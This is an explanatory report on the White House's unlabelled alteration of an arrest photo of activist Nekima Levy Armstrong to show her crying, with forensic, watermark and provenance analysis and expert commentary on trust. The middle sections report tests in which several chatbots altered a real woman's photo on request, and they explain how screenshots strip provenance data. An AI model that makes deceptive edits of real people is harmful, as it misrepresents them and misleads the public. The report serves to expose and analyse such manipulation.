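# Expert concern over the White House's altered photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest

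## The arrest, the two photos and how the change was noticed

On 22 January 2026, federal agents in Minnesota arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney who had helped lead a protest inside a St. Paul church four days earlier. That morning Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photo of the arrest on X in which Levy Armstrong's face is calm. About half an hour later, the official White House account posted an altered version without disclosing the change. The scene is the same, but her mouth is open, her forehead is creased and tears are running down her cheeks.

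Misinformation researchers, image-forensics specialists and press photographers warned that a doctored picture from the White House would erode public trust and give people a reason to doubt genuine official images. The White House answered that the picture was a meme.

AI-generated and AI-edited images are easy to confuse. An AI-generated image is produced entirely by a model, usually from a written description. Two days before the arrest, President Trump had posted one that showed him holding an American flag in Greenland beside Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. An AI-edited image starts from a real photograph. Following a user's instruction, the software redraws part of the photo and keeps the rest close to the original, which makes the false part easier to believe.

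A deepfake is realistic synthetic or altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Reporters could not determine that day which software the White House had used, but the altered photo fits the definition regardless.

### The protest at Cities Church

Levy Armstrong was well known in Minnesota long before the arrest. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying* (2026), she moved there in 2003 to work at the University of St. Thomas School of Law, where she became founding director of a civil rights legal clinic. She later served as president of the Minneapolis chapter of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and advised Black Lives Matter. She also helped lead protests after the deaths of Jamar Clark, Philando Castile and George Floyd in encounters with police.

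The church protest followed the killing of Renee Good, a 37-year-old mother of three. An officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants, shot her in Minneapolis on 7 January. ICE was then running a large enforcement campaign in the Twin Cities. In December the Minnesota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union had sued over the agency's tactics, and one of the officials it named was David Easterwood, acting director of ICE's St. Paul field office.

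Easterwood was also a pastor at Cities Church, a Southern Baptist congregation in St. Paul. Levy Armstrong told reporters that she noticed his name in the lawsuit, looked him up, saw him at a press conference with Noem and then found him on the church's list of pastors, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Activists interrupt Sunday church service, say pastor works for ICE* (2026). She asked other Black women organisers to help her plan an action.

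About three dozen people went into the Sunday service on 18 January, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Levy Armstrong stood up from a pew to address the lead pastor, Jonathan Parnell, during his sermon. Protesters chanted "ICE out" and "Justice for Renee Good", and Parnell told them "Shame on you." Easterwood was not leading the service, and a congregant told Levy Armstrong that he was not there that day. After about 15 minutes, the church's musicians began to play over the chanting. The protest inside lasted at least 23 minutes, based on the livestream described in Word&Way's *Protesters Disrupt Southern Baptist Church of Pastor Who Leads ICE Office* (2026).

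Accounts differed on how disruptive the protest was. Marcus reported in *White House appears to admit it altered image of Minnesota protester's arrest* that video shows some worshippers leaving and others looking afraid or uncomfortable. The church's leaders called the protesters "agitators" who had accosted members of the congregation. The office of Governor Tim Walz, a critic of ICE's tactics in the state, told reporters that he "in no way supports interrupting a place of worship". Levy Armstrong said that people kept praying and singing throughout, and that some talked with the protesters.

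The Justice Department announced an investigation the same day. Before travelling to Minnesota that week, Vance promised that the protesters would go to prison "so long as we have the power to do so" (GBH, 2026).

### Thirty-two minutes

Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, had offered to have her turn herself in. The administration insisted on an arrest, Kushner said, and her husband, Marques Armstrong, recalled about 50 agents coming for her. "They wanted a spectacle," he told reporters. Agents also arrested William Kelly and Chauntyll Allen, a St. Paul school board member, that day.

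Attorney General Pam Bondi announced Levy Armstrong's arrest on X at 9:28 a.m. Eastern time (8:28 in Minnesota). Noem posted the original photo at 10:21, and the White House posted the altered one at 10:54. These times come from an Associated Press fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal, *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*. *FAKE Photo Shows Activist Nekima Levy Armstrong Crying During Arrest* (Thompson, 2026) gives the same times for the two photos.

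X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number. Decoding the numbers for these two posts gives times of 10:21:45 and 10:54:11, which are 32 minutes and 26 seconds apart. Some accounts say the White House version followed "within hours", which makes the gap sound far longer than it was.

Noem wrote in her caption that Levy Armstrong had "played a key role in orchestrating the Church Riots in St. Paul". She named the federal charge and added that "there is no first amendment right to obstruct someone from practicing their religion". Above its version, the White House wrote "WE DO NOT TOLERATE ATTACKS ON PLACES OF WORSHIP." The picture had the word "ARRESTED" across it, with "FAR-LEFT AGITATOR NEKIMA LEVY ARMSTRONG FOR ORCHESTRATING CHURCH RIOTS IN MINNESOTA" beneath that and the White House's name at the bottom.

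Most of this wording came from earlier statements. The line about places of worship repeats Bondi's announcement word for word, and "orchestrating" and "church riots" are Noem's words. The White House added the phrase "far-left agitator" and the tears in the photo.

The edit seems to have originated with the White House account, or at least to have reached the public through it. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* reports that several image search tools found no earlier copy of the altered photo online. These tools don't index the whole web, so an earlier copy could exist in a private chat or obscure forum. Vance then reposted the altered photo from his own account, CBS News reported.

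By Thursday afternoon the White House post had about 2.5 million views, according to a Washington Post article that the Daily Herald ran as *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. X counts a view each time the post appears on a user's screen, so the number of people who saw it there is smaller. But the count excludes people who saw the picture in a screenshot or a news report, many of whom saw it beside the original.

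### How people spotted the change

NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* observed that the altered photo was highly realistic, had no watermark or other sign of editing, and was recognizable as altered only beside the earlier version. But the earlier version was also on X, in a cabinet secretary's feed, and many people following the arrest had just seen it.

Anna Bower, a senior editor at the legal affairs site Lawfare, publicly asked the White House and its press secretary whether someone had digitally altered the photo to make the defendant appear to cry. She pointed out that the defendant was not crying in Noem's photo. Mediaite's *The White House Confirms It Altered Photo of Arrested Protester* collected her post and others like it. People other than the administration's critics were also suspicious. InsiderWire, an account that bills itself as "News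 for Patriots by Patriots", wrote, "Great job! But why use an AI photo?" The podcaster Jordan Crowder wrote, "Not just ai. Bad ai."

Drew Harwell, a technology reporter at The Washington Post, described the edit on Bluesky at 1:14 p.m. Eastern, two hours and twenty minutes after the White House post. Dupré, in *White House Uses AI to Alter Protester's Face So That She's Sobbing*, noticed that Levy Armstrong wears bright pink lipstick in the original photo and none in the altered one. Daniel Dale, CNN's fact-checker, asked the White House about the picture. It replied with a link to a post by Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, and Dale reported this reply as confirmation that the image was fake. The ID number of Dorr's post dates it to 1:51 p.m., just under three hours after the altered photo went up.

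The change was noticed by comparing the White House's photo with the one Noem had posted earlier. Without Noem's post, outsiders would have had only the word of Levy Armstrong's lawyer and family as evidence against the White House's version until Friday, when Levy Armstrong's side released a video of the arrest.

X users also added a Community Note to the White House post. They described the image as "digitally altered" and pointed out that the White House had added no disclaimer, according to PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026). Volunteers write these short corrections and rate one another's drafts, and X displays a note once enough raters who usually disagree have found it helpful.

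Volunteers did not all agree that a correction was useful. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2026) preserves one draft that took its wording from Thompson's fact check. It also shows that a participant rated the draft "not helpful" at 2:42 p.m. The draft's number, read in the same way as the posts' numbers, suggests that its writer submitted it at about 1:29 p.m., more than two and a half hours after the altered photo went up.

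### What happened at the arrest

Kushner was present when the agents took Levy Armstrong away. "She was completely calm and composed and rational," he told the Associated Press. "There was no one crying." Her husband told supporters outside the St. Paul courthouse that she had stood tall and walked without tears. Her defence lawyer and husband are not neutral witnesses, but there was also a recording.

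Marques Armstrong had filmed the arrest, and the family released his video on Friday 23 January. It runs for more than seven minutes and shows agents handcuffing Levy Armstrong and leading her into a government vehicle. Brook and Raza (2026) viewed the video and reported in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* that she never appears to cry. She asks the agents to treat her "with dignity and respect", and later tells them that the arrest is "a significant abuse of power". One agent replies that he is not there for a political debate.

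The video ends at the vehicle, so it doesn't show whether Levy Armstrong cried later that day. That hardly matters for the altered photo, which depicts a single moment. Noem's picture shows the same moment, and it came from the government.

An exchange in the same video became awkward for the administration. An agent holds up a phone, apparently recording, and Levy Armstrong asks why. "It's not going to be on Twitter," the agent answers. "It's not going to be on anything like that." The agent then explains, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

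Mediaite's *Woman In AI-Altered Image Posted By White House* says both published photos appear to be frames from footage of the arrest, probably shot by one of the agents, judging by the angle. No official has confirmed this. If so, Noem's post already broke the agent's assurance, before anyone at the White House altered the picture. Levy Armstrong described the exchange to the CNN host Erin Burnett hours after her release. She recalled that the agent, whom she took to be from the FBI, had "a smirk on his face" and told her he had simply been asked to record.

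Levy Armstrong did not see the White House post when it appeared. A magistrate judge granted her bond on Thursday, but the government said it would appeal and she stayed in custody. Officers took her and Allen in shackles from the federal courthouse to the Sherburne County Jail, she said in Democracy Now!'s *Trumped-Up Charges*. Her husband told her about the photo while she was in custody. On Friday morning, during a call with him from jail, she recorded an audio message accusing the administration of using AI to manipulate images of her arrest. The jail released her later that day.

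## Forensic evidence of what was changed and how

Comparison with Noem's picture proves that someone altered the White House's version. No test has identified the software used, but the evidence suggests it was a generative AI tool.

### Comparing the two photos

When the original of a suspect photo is available, the simplest test is an overlay. The examiner scales both pictures to the same size, lays one over the other and flips between them. Only the parts the editor changed appear to jump.

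Hany Farid, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and helped found the image-forensics firm GetReal Security, determined on the day of the arrest that someone had manipulated the White House's image, the Daily Herald reported. The Guardian published a slider that let readers compare the two versions of the photo, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

Thompson, a fact-checker at Lead Stories, made an animated overlay with InVID-WeVerify, a browser plug-in for checking images. The background, the arresting officer's body, and the pixelated blur covering the officer's face are the same in both photos.

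The matching blur on the officer's face is especially useful evidence because someone added it after the picture was taken. The match is far better explained by both photos coming from a single file, in which the face was already blurred, than by the White House picking another frame from the same footage in which Levy Armstrong was crying. Staff would have had to blur the officer's face separately in that frame, and the officer and the blur would be unlikely to line up so exactly with Noem's version.

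An overlay can't show which of two pictures was altered, so on its own it leaves open the possibility that someone edited a crying face into a calm one. Other evidence rules that out here. Levy Armstrong never appears to cry in Marques Armstrong's video of the arrest, and the White House's reply defended the picture as a meme and did not dispute the change.

The differences are mostly in Levy Armstrong herself. In the altered photo, she is in tears, her mouth is open, her forehead is creased, her brows are drawn together and her pink lipstick is gone. The New York Times also observed that her skin appears darker, in a report whose text is preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

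Critics saw a racial meaning in the darker skin, but the pictures alone can't show whether anyone darkened it deliberately. Someone could have asked a generative tool to do it or adjusted the tone by hand, but a generative tool can also shift colours without being told to when it redraws a face.

The alteration was easy to show only because Noem had already posted the original, as EFF pointed out. With only the White House's version, an examiner would have had to search for inconsistent lighting, noise or compression in a file that X had compressed for display. Such traces are harder to find and to explain to the public than a face that changes between two otherwise matching pictures.

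### An AI detector and some imitations

The Times also ran both photos through Resemble.AI, a commercial detection system. The system classified Noem's photo as real and found signs of manipulation on Levy Armstrong's face in the White House's version.

Detectors of this kind usually train on large collections of real and fake pictures, learning statistical patterns that tend to separate the two groups. They then score a new picture by how closely it fits each group. A "real" result means that the system found no sign of the kinds of fakery it looks for. It can't mean that the picture is unedited, since Noem's photo has a pixelated face in the middle.

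These scores can be badly wrong. Novak (2026), in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, tested fake pictures of the president that were circulating in late 2026. The detector ZeroGPT rated one "93% real", and another tool also called it real with high confidence, although the files carried an invisible watermark from OpenAI's image tools. Resemble.AI is a different product and may well be more accurate, but its result is convincing here mainly because it picked out the same area as the overlays.

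Reporters at the Times then tried to recreate the altered photo. They gave Noem's picture to two chatbots, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and asked for the same change. Both produced images nearly identical to the White House's.

This experiment shows that anyone with Noem's photo and a consumer chatbot could have made the picture. It is also some evidence that the White House used a chatbot. There are many ways to paint a sobbing face by hand, so an artist's version would be less likely to resemble a chatbot's so closely. That evidence is limited because "nearly identical" was the reporters' own judgement, and every version started from the same photo, so most of each picture would have matched anyway. Two rival products also gave such similar results that the resemblance doesn't show which one the White House used, if it used either.

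The following week, Gizmodo's *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?* reported a test of which chatbots would make the edit. Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT altered the photo to show Levy Armstrong crying. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused, and Claude replied that adding a manipulated expression to a real person's photo could misrepresent them. Grok was down when Gizmodo tried it, but the Times had already got the picture it wanted from Grok.

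Gizmodo's results show only how a few products responded that week, and different wording might have changed some answers. Claude also had no built-in image generator at the time, so its refusal is weak evidence that a safeguard prevented anything. Still, at least three of the best-known chatbots would put tears on the face of a real, identifiable woman under arrest. Gizmodo concluded that the generator behind the White House's picture was unknown.

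The timing of the posts is also weak evidence of whether the photo was altered with AI or by hand. The White House posted its version half an hour after Noem posted hers, which is plenty of time for a chatbot and might be enough for a skilled retoucher. White House staff could also have received the file before Noem posted it, which would have given them more time.

### SynthID and The Intercept's three answers

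A watermark test could, in principle, have linked the altered photo to a particular company. Google puts a watermark called SynthID into the output of its AI tools. One neural network adds the watermark by adjusting the colours of pixels across the picture, by amounts too small for a person to notice. A second network, trained together with the first, estimates whether the resulting pattern is present. The training includes damaged copies so that the detector can still find the pattern after someone crops or compresses the file.

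A positive result is strong evidence that one of the participating AI tools processed the file, but it doesn't show what the tool did. *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna* (Novak, 2026) describes an example from November 2026. Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, posted a real photo of a football game he was watching at home with his father, after using AI to blur some framed family pictures in the room. The tool put its watermark on the whole image. Two public watermark checkers flagged the photo when users tested it, and a Community Note then called it "AI-generated".

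A negative SynthID result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because many AI tools don't use SynthID. OpenAI joined the programme only in May 2026, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*. If the White House had used ChatGPT in January, a SynthID check would have found nothing.

In January the general public could check for SynthID only by asking Gemini. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how its reporters did so on the day of the arrest. They uploaded the White House's image as saved from X, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's photo. Gemini answered that, based on SynthID, Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two files, and that Noem's photo appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story attributing the edit to Google's AI.

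A few hours later, a Google spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the result and asked for the exact files. The Intercept sent them and ran the check again. This time Gemini did not mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name. It called the White House's image "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which is true only of the other picture. Less than an hour later, a third attempt produced a negative SynthID result. Gemini answered that the image "was not made with Google AI" and added that it couldn't rule out other companies' tools.

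The Intercept pointed out that the system might have wrongly reported a watermark at first or missed a real one later. Google never explained the discrepancy. Katelin Jabbari, a Google communications manager, kept asking whether the reporters could repeat their first result, since "none of us here have been able to". The reporters had not saved the exact wording of their first question, which made it harder to retrace what had happened.

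The reporters also used the detector only through Gemini, a language model. Gemini can send a file to the detector, but it then generates its own answer, which can be wrong. The second reply, which described the wrong face, is an obvious example.

Even Gemini's first reply included the claim that markers in the files indicated the use of Google's tools "to alter the subject's appearance", although the SynthID watermark carries no information about what an edit changed. Gemini had Noem's photo in the same conversation, so it may have detected the difference between the faces and wrongly attributed it to the markers. The detector could still have correctly identified a watermark.

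A later fault showed that the chatbot could misreport such results. In July 2026, Schenk (2026, *Warning*) uploaded real and AI-made photos and videos to Gemini in four separate chats. Each time, Gemini repeated its result for the first file when he asked about the next one, even if only one had a watermark. Google told Schenk on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and his tests appeared to confirm this.

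The fault Schenk found doesn't explain The Intercept's results well. It made Gemini's verdicts the same, but in The Intercept's first test Gemini gave different verdicts on files in a single chat. His finding does show that Gemini could misreport a SynthID result even when the underlying detector was working.

On 24 January The Intercept revised its story, explaining in a dated note that it had removed the word "Google" from the headline and added a description of the contradictory tests. A repost of *White House Doctored Photo With Google AI* preserves the original headline. The line beneath the revised headline still said that The Intercept's analysis had "indicated" the use of Google's tools, a stronger claim than the three answers together support. Google's staff had the same files and could not get a positive result, which counts somewhat against the first answer, although Google had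 an interest in the outcome.

A cleaner test became possible on 7 October 2026, when Google opened a standalone SynthID detector to everyone (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It accepts a file directly instead of through a chatbot. A positive result for the White House's image would be good evidence that Google's AI had processed it, but a negative result would not rule out ChatGPT, Grok or ordinary editing software.

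### Why no label reached viewers

Provenance data is a record, attached to an image file, of where the picture came from and what people have done to it. A detector instead looks for traces of editing after the fact. The main standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

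A camera or editing program that follows the C2PA standard keeps a record of each step, such as taking the photo, cropping it or changing it with generative AI. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the picture does, then stores the hash in the record and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A viewer's software uses a matching public key to check who signed the record, then calculates the hash again. If someone has since edited the picture in a program that doesn't follow the standard, the hashes won't match and the check fails.

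But the record is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include it, and many social media sites discard attached data when a user uploads a picture. Most pictures online have no recorded history, so viewers have no particular reason to be suspicious of one without it.

C2PA could have warned people about the altered photo only if the editing software had recorded the change, the White House had left the record in place, and X had kept it and shown it to users. The White House controlled the file and chose not to disclose the edit. Provenance data is most useful to a publisher who wants to prove that a picture is genuine. If the agents had signed the original when they recorded it, Noem's photo would have been easier to authenticate, but that would not have put a warning on the White House's post.

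Even if the image carried a SynthID watermark, it could not have warned people scrolling through X either. The watermark is invisible by design, so a viewer would first have had to become suspicious, save the picture and ask Gemini about it. Viewers did get a label in the form of a Community Note, which Briefly's *White House uses AI to alter image of arrested anti-ICE protestor* quotes as "Digitally altered image. See original arrest photo here." The note, too, relied on the original being public.

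In late January, Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, predicted that one technical remedy, C2PA's system, was at least a year away from wide adoption, according to *Trump’s use of AI images pushes new boundaries, further eroding public trust* (2026), an Associated Press report published by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Ten months later, watermark checking has improved considerably. For part of 2026, users had to know which company's checker to try. In a small test by eWeek, Gemini recognised a cropped image from Google's own model but missed one from ChatGPT. OpenAI's checker recognised an original ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it, and it also missed Gemini's images. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the detector Google opened in October reads SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean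 company Kakao, with Apple due to follow. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) cautions that finding no watermark doesn't prove a file is human-made.

This progress is in watermarks, however, and Carrasco's forecast was about records of a picture's history. The argument over Khanna's photo suggests that Carrasco was about right. A C2PA record that survived the upload could have shown that the file began as a photograph and was later edited with an AI tool. Instead, X users had only a watermark result and a note that treated it as proof of fabrication. Marsden's *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note* reported Khanna's explanation that the edit was for his family's privacy. To support this explanation, Khanna had to post a second copy of the picture with plain white boxes over the framed photos.

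A watermark checker might return the same result whether a congressman blurred his family photos or the White House added tears to Levy Armstrong's face. Telling these edits apart still requires the original image or a trustworthy record of it.

### What can be said about the use of AI

The White House posted an altered photo. The overlays prove the alteration, and the video of the arrest and the White House's response leave no serious doubt that the version it posted is the false one.

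The editor probably used AI, but this has not been proven. The near-identical copies from Gemini and Grok are the best evidence. The missing lipstick and darker skin also suggest AI, because a generative tool that redraws a face often changes details nobody mentioned, while a retoucher adding tears by hand would have no need to touch them. However, the Daily Herald reported that the editor could have used either AI or more traditional software, and no official has said which. The two categories also overlap, because programs such as Photoshop now include generative tools.

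The evidence therefore supports describing the image as an altered photo, probably edited with generative AI. It does not support calling the image "AI-generated", because most of it is Noem's photograph, and it does not support naming Google or any other company as the tool's maker.

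## What the experts and professional bodies said

By the end of 22 January there was no serious doubt that the White House's picture was false. Experts and professional bodies then warned about the consequences of a government posting such a picture as if it were a record of an arrest.

Reporters chose most of the people who gave these warnings. On the day of the arrest, The Washington Post quoted Hany Farid and Don Moynihan, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy. Five days later, the Associated Press quoted five outside commentators in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026). Michael Spikes, Ramesh Srinivasan and Jeremy Carrasco warned of harm. David Rand of Cornell University questioned the White House's use of the word "meme", and Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, generally praised its social media team. Two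 journalists' associations and the digital-rights group EFF published their own statements.

Reporters covering a doctored photo naturally call people who already work on deception. Neither article quoted anyone who expected the effect on public trust to be small, so we can't tell from these speakers' agreement how common their view is among researchers. Some of the coverage also made the warnings sound like findings. The Philadelphia Inquirer published the same Associated Press report under the title *Trump’s use of AI images pushes new boundaries*, and its headline described the images as "further eroding public trust". In the text, experts "fear" that this will happen.

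### The duty to be accurate

"The government should be a place where you can trust the information," Spikes, who researches news media literacy at Northwestern University, told the Associated Press, because it has a responsibility to be accurate. He said an altered image from a credible source "crystallizes an idea of what's happening" when it ought to show what is actually happening. He thought the White House's behaviour was eroding the trust people should have in the federal government and inflaming the distrust that news organisations and universities already face.

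Spikes's claim about duty is an ethical judgement. If officials owe the public accurate pictures, the White House failed that duty even if the altered photo fooled nobody. His claim about the erosion of trust is empirical, and he gave no measurement for it. The claim would be doubtful if people who learned of the altered photo still trusted federal information as much as similar people who had never heard of it. A drop in trust in a national poll would be poor evidence, because so much else happened in January, including two fatal shootings by federal agents in Minneapolis.

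Spikes said he was "always kind of skeptical of the term trust". He had reason to be, since it is sensible to trust an unreliable source less. If trust held steady after the White House's picture turned out to be false, that might only mean that many people hadn't heard or didn't mind.

Will Saletan, a journalist at The Bulwark, wrote that the White House "should be presumptively disbelieved in all matters", in a post quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams. Saletan saw distrust as the right response, which is compatible with Spikes's view that lost trust is a harm. The public is worse off with a government it can't believe, even if it is right not to believe it.

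The ethics committee of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) asked the administration on 23 January to take the picture down, according to Phoenix SPJ's *SPJ calls on administration to remove fake image of Minneapolis protester* (2026). The committee called it "deeply hypocritical" for the White House to complain of "fake news" while knowingly distributing a false image, and objected to spending taxpayers' money to make one. It also criticised its own profession, saying "authority bias" has too often led newsrooms to republish government text and pictures with little scrutiny.

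Data & Society's *When AI-Altered Media Becomes a Due Process Crisis* describes the same habit more generally, saying that people have long presumed official images are accurate, but that such images are now easier to alter and distribute. The SPJ committee was in effect asking journalists to give up that presumption and check a government handout as they would a stranger's upload, which is good advice whether or not public trust falls.

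An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026), published a month after the arrest, used the photo in a broader argument about self-government. It argued that citizens who govern themselves have to negotiate with one another, and can't do that responsibly without some confidence that others are telling the truth. It therefore called public lying "arguably the worst possible offense" against such a society. This is an ethical argument, so most of it would hold even if a survey found no loss of trust.

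### Doubt about genuine official pictures

Farid told The Washington Post that people would look at the government's pictures of Venezuelan drug boats and ask, "why should we believe you?" Since September 2025 the US military had been attacking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs, and much of the public evidence was short clips released by the government itself.

The example is well chosen. Outsiders could check the altered photo because Levy Armstrong's husband was filming her arrest and Noem had already posted the original. When the military destroys a boat at sea, there is usually no bystander with a phone, so the public has to trust the government's pictures or go without. A reputation for doctoring photos therefore does the most damage where outsiders can't check them.

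Farid's prediction holds only if people hear that the picture was false, blame the White House for it, and become more doubtful of other pictures as a result, including some from other parts of the government. Any of these steps could fail. Supporters might dismiss the altered photo as a joke and trust the boat footage as much as before. Opponents might have disbelieved that footage already, so the photo would change few minds. The clearest evidence against Farid would be an experiment in which people who had just learned about the altered photo believed genuine official images as readily as people who had not.

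Farid also distinguished this picture from the administration's cruder ones. Trump had posted a video showing him dumping feces on protesters from a fighter jet, which Farid called "tasteless and disturbing" but not designed to deceive. He put the arrest photo "on the deceptive side" because it was manipulated, unlabelled and easy to believe.

Farid told CBS News that posts like this one gave the public less and less reason to trust whatever the White House shares. He is chief science officer of GetReal Security, a company that stands to gain when people worry about manipulated media. That interest hardly matters for his overlay of the two photos, which others repeated, but it is a reason to want independent evidence for his forecast about public trust, on which he has no special data.

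An early sign of the problem he described appeared on the day of the arrest. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS by email that pictures of ICE detainees, which Trump had shown to reporters earlier that week, "were not digitally altered". The same email defended the account's habit of posting memes. The White House was already having to tell journalists which of its pictures were real, and it offered only its own word as support. This is evidence of doubt among journalists, but it is weak evidence about the wider public.

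Such doubt also predated the altered photo. Adam Rose, a fellow at the Starling Lab, a Stanford-based programme for authenticating digital records, discussed an earlier case in an article for the journalism nonprofit Poynter (2026). When Trump posted a photo of the captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs in early January, journalists hesitated to accept it, and The New York Times got little help from AI detectors. Rose attributed the difficulty to earlier AI-manipulated posts. This is the effect Farid predicted, but it came more than two weeks before the White House altered Levy Armstrong's face. The case supports his general point, but it also makes it harder to say how much the altered photo added to the doubt.

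Rose's warning, published on 2 February, went further than Farid's. He thought the greatest long-term danger from AI was "the collapse of trust in real evidence", whoever supplies it. His example was a video of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had killed in Minneapolis in January. It showed an earlier encounter between Pretti and federal agents, and journalists answered commenters who insisted it was AI-generated.

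Rose connected this with the liar's dividend, the benefit someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when people know that fakes are common. The Pretti case is a real example, but it is hard to weigh because social media comments don't show how many viewers doubted the video, and some of those who called it fake may just have disliked what it showed. Another of Rose's examples fits less well. After Trump repeatedly mixed up Greenland and Iceland on camera, the White House press secretary told a reporter that he hadn't, but that denial didn't depend on anyone believing the video was fake.

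### Whether this was a new kind of propaganda

Moynihan told The Washington Post that the country had reached "a new level of manipulative propaganda" because the White House's change was subtle, unlike earlier, obvious fakes. He said "we're in new territory" when an image "looks completely plausible" but someone has altered it to demean the person under arrest.

Moynihan was blunter on Bluesky, where he called the picture "the first example I've seen" of an American government using AI to misrepresent real events to deceive the public, and wrote of "Stalinesque levels of propaganda". Steve Benen quoted the post in an MS NOW column, an extract of which appears in a forum thread started by BlueWaveNeverEnd (2026), *White House posts digitally altered image of woman arrested after ICE protest*.

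The claim of novelty can be checked against earlier cases. The White House had shared pictures of its targets in tears before, and Common Dreams called this "a house style of sorts". One such picture, from March 2025, imitated the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli and showed Virginia Basora-Gonzalez, a convicted fentanyl trafficker, weeping in handcuffs during her arrest by ICE. In July 2025 the White House account altered the official portrait of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman who had criticised an immigration raid, to show him in tears, and called him "Cryin' Jimmy".

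Pictures of opponents crying were therefore not new by January. But viewers could see that the Ghibli picture was a drawing, and the mocking nickname made the purpose of the Gomez portrait clear. The altered photo of Levy Armstrong had no such clue and was presented as showing a real event from that morning.

A closer precedent is a video Trump posted in the summer of 2025 that appeared to show the FBI arresting Barack Obama. The Washington Post counted it among the administration's more realistic fakes. Viewers could still have worked out that it was false, because the arrest of a former president would have been reported everywhere. The altered photo of Levy Armstrong was more plausible because she really had been arrested, and people often cry when that happens. Moynihan's claim holds up if "new" means a realistic, unlabelled change to a picture of a real event. One earlier example from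 an American administration would refute it, but he said only that he hadn't seen one.

The comparison with Stalin fits the method, but the conditions were different. Soviet retouchers removed Nikolai Yezhov, a former head of the secret police, from a photograph that showed him walking beside Stalin. Few Soviet citizens could have found the original, let alone published it. Noem's original photo was on the same website as the altered version, and American news organisations published the two side by side within hours.

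Moynihan's reference to intent is also less well supported than the rest. The post shows that the White House published the picture without a label, but not what the staff expected viewers to believe. Rand called the picture's purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier cartoons.

Another MS NOW opinion piece quoted in the forum thread argued that the tears made Levy Armstrong look like someone who was only playing at being a radical and who broke down at the first difficulty. In its view, this would invite Trump's supporters to laugh at her and encourage his opponents to see their own resistance as fragile. This reading is plausible, but the extract cites no evidence that viewers took the picture that way.

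### Permission to copy, and help from the platforms

Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, worried less about this picture than about the ones that would follow. He told the Associated Press that when the White House and other officials share AI-generated content, they invite ordinary people to post more of it. They also give permission to others "in positions of credibility and power", such as policymakers, to share synthetic content without a label, he said. He said social media platforms add to the problem because they "algorithmically privilege" extreme and conspiratorial material, which AI tools can produce easily.

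The claim about permission is a prediction that others will imitate the White House. It is hard to test because AI-made videos about ICE were already spreading before 22 January. After an officer shot Renee Good in her car on 7 January, several fabricated clips appeared of women driving away from ICE officers who had told them to stop. Politicians had also used deepfakes before the White House post. NOTUS recalled that the National Republican Senatorial Committee defended its own deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, in 2025.

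A rise in unlabelled fakes after January would therefore not prove Srinivasan right, since the number was probably rising anyway. Better evidence would be that some officials began posting realistic fakes only after the White House did, or cited its example when challenged. It would count against his claim if officials who had followed the controversy were no more likely to post such pictures than those who had missed it. Vance's repost of the altered photo is weak evidence because he was sharing the White House's picture and belongs to the same administration.

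His point about platforms describes how their ranking systems behave, and researchers can study it without reference to this case. It fits the altered photo only loosely, because a woman crying during an arrest is neither extreme nor conspiratorial. If a ranking system did favour the post, the argument around it is a more likely reason. Henry, the Republican consultant, told the Associated Press that a fierce reaction helps such a post go viral. If so, people who objected to the picture were among those who spread it furthest.

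### Whether viewers can tell

Carrasco, who makes videos that teach people to recognise AI fakes, believed most viewers can't tell when a video is fake. He thought a viewer would notice even a blatant error, such as gibberish on a street sign, only in the "best-case scenario". He wondered whether people would know "what's real or not when it actually matters".

The Associated Press included his remarks in an article about the altered photo, but he was talking about the AI-made videos of confrontations with ICE that were then filling social media, not about how people had reacted to the photo. He thought most of the videos came from accounts "engagement farming", or posting whatever attracts clicks, and that some opponents of ICE were watching them as "fan fiction". He was drawing on his experience of debunking videos, so he knows the fakes well but has a less reliable picture of the average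 viewer.

CBS News described "a flood of comments" on the White House post, many from people who thought the image appeared manipulated. These comments are weak evidence against him, because people who comment are a small and unusual part of an audience, and some had just seen Noem's version. They reveal almost nothing about what people who didn't comment thought. Common Dreams, like NOTUS, judged that the alteration was hard to see without the original.

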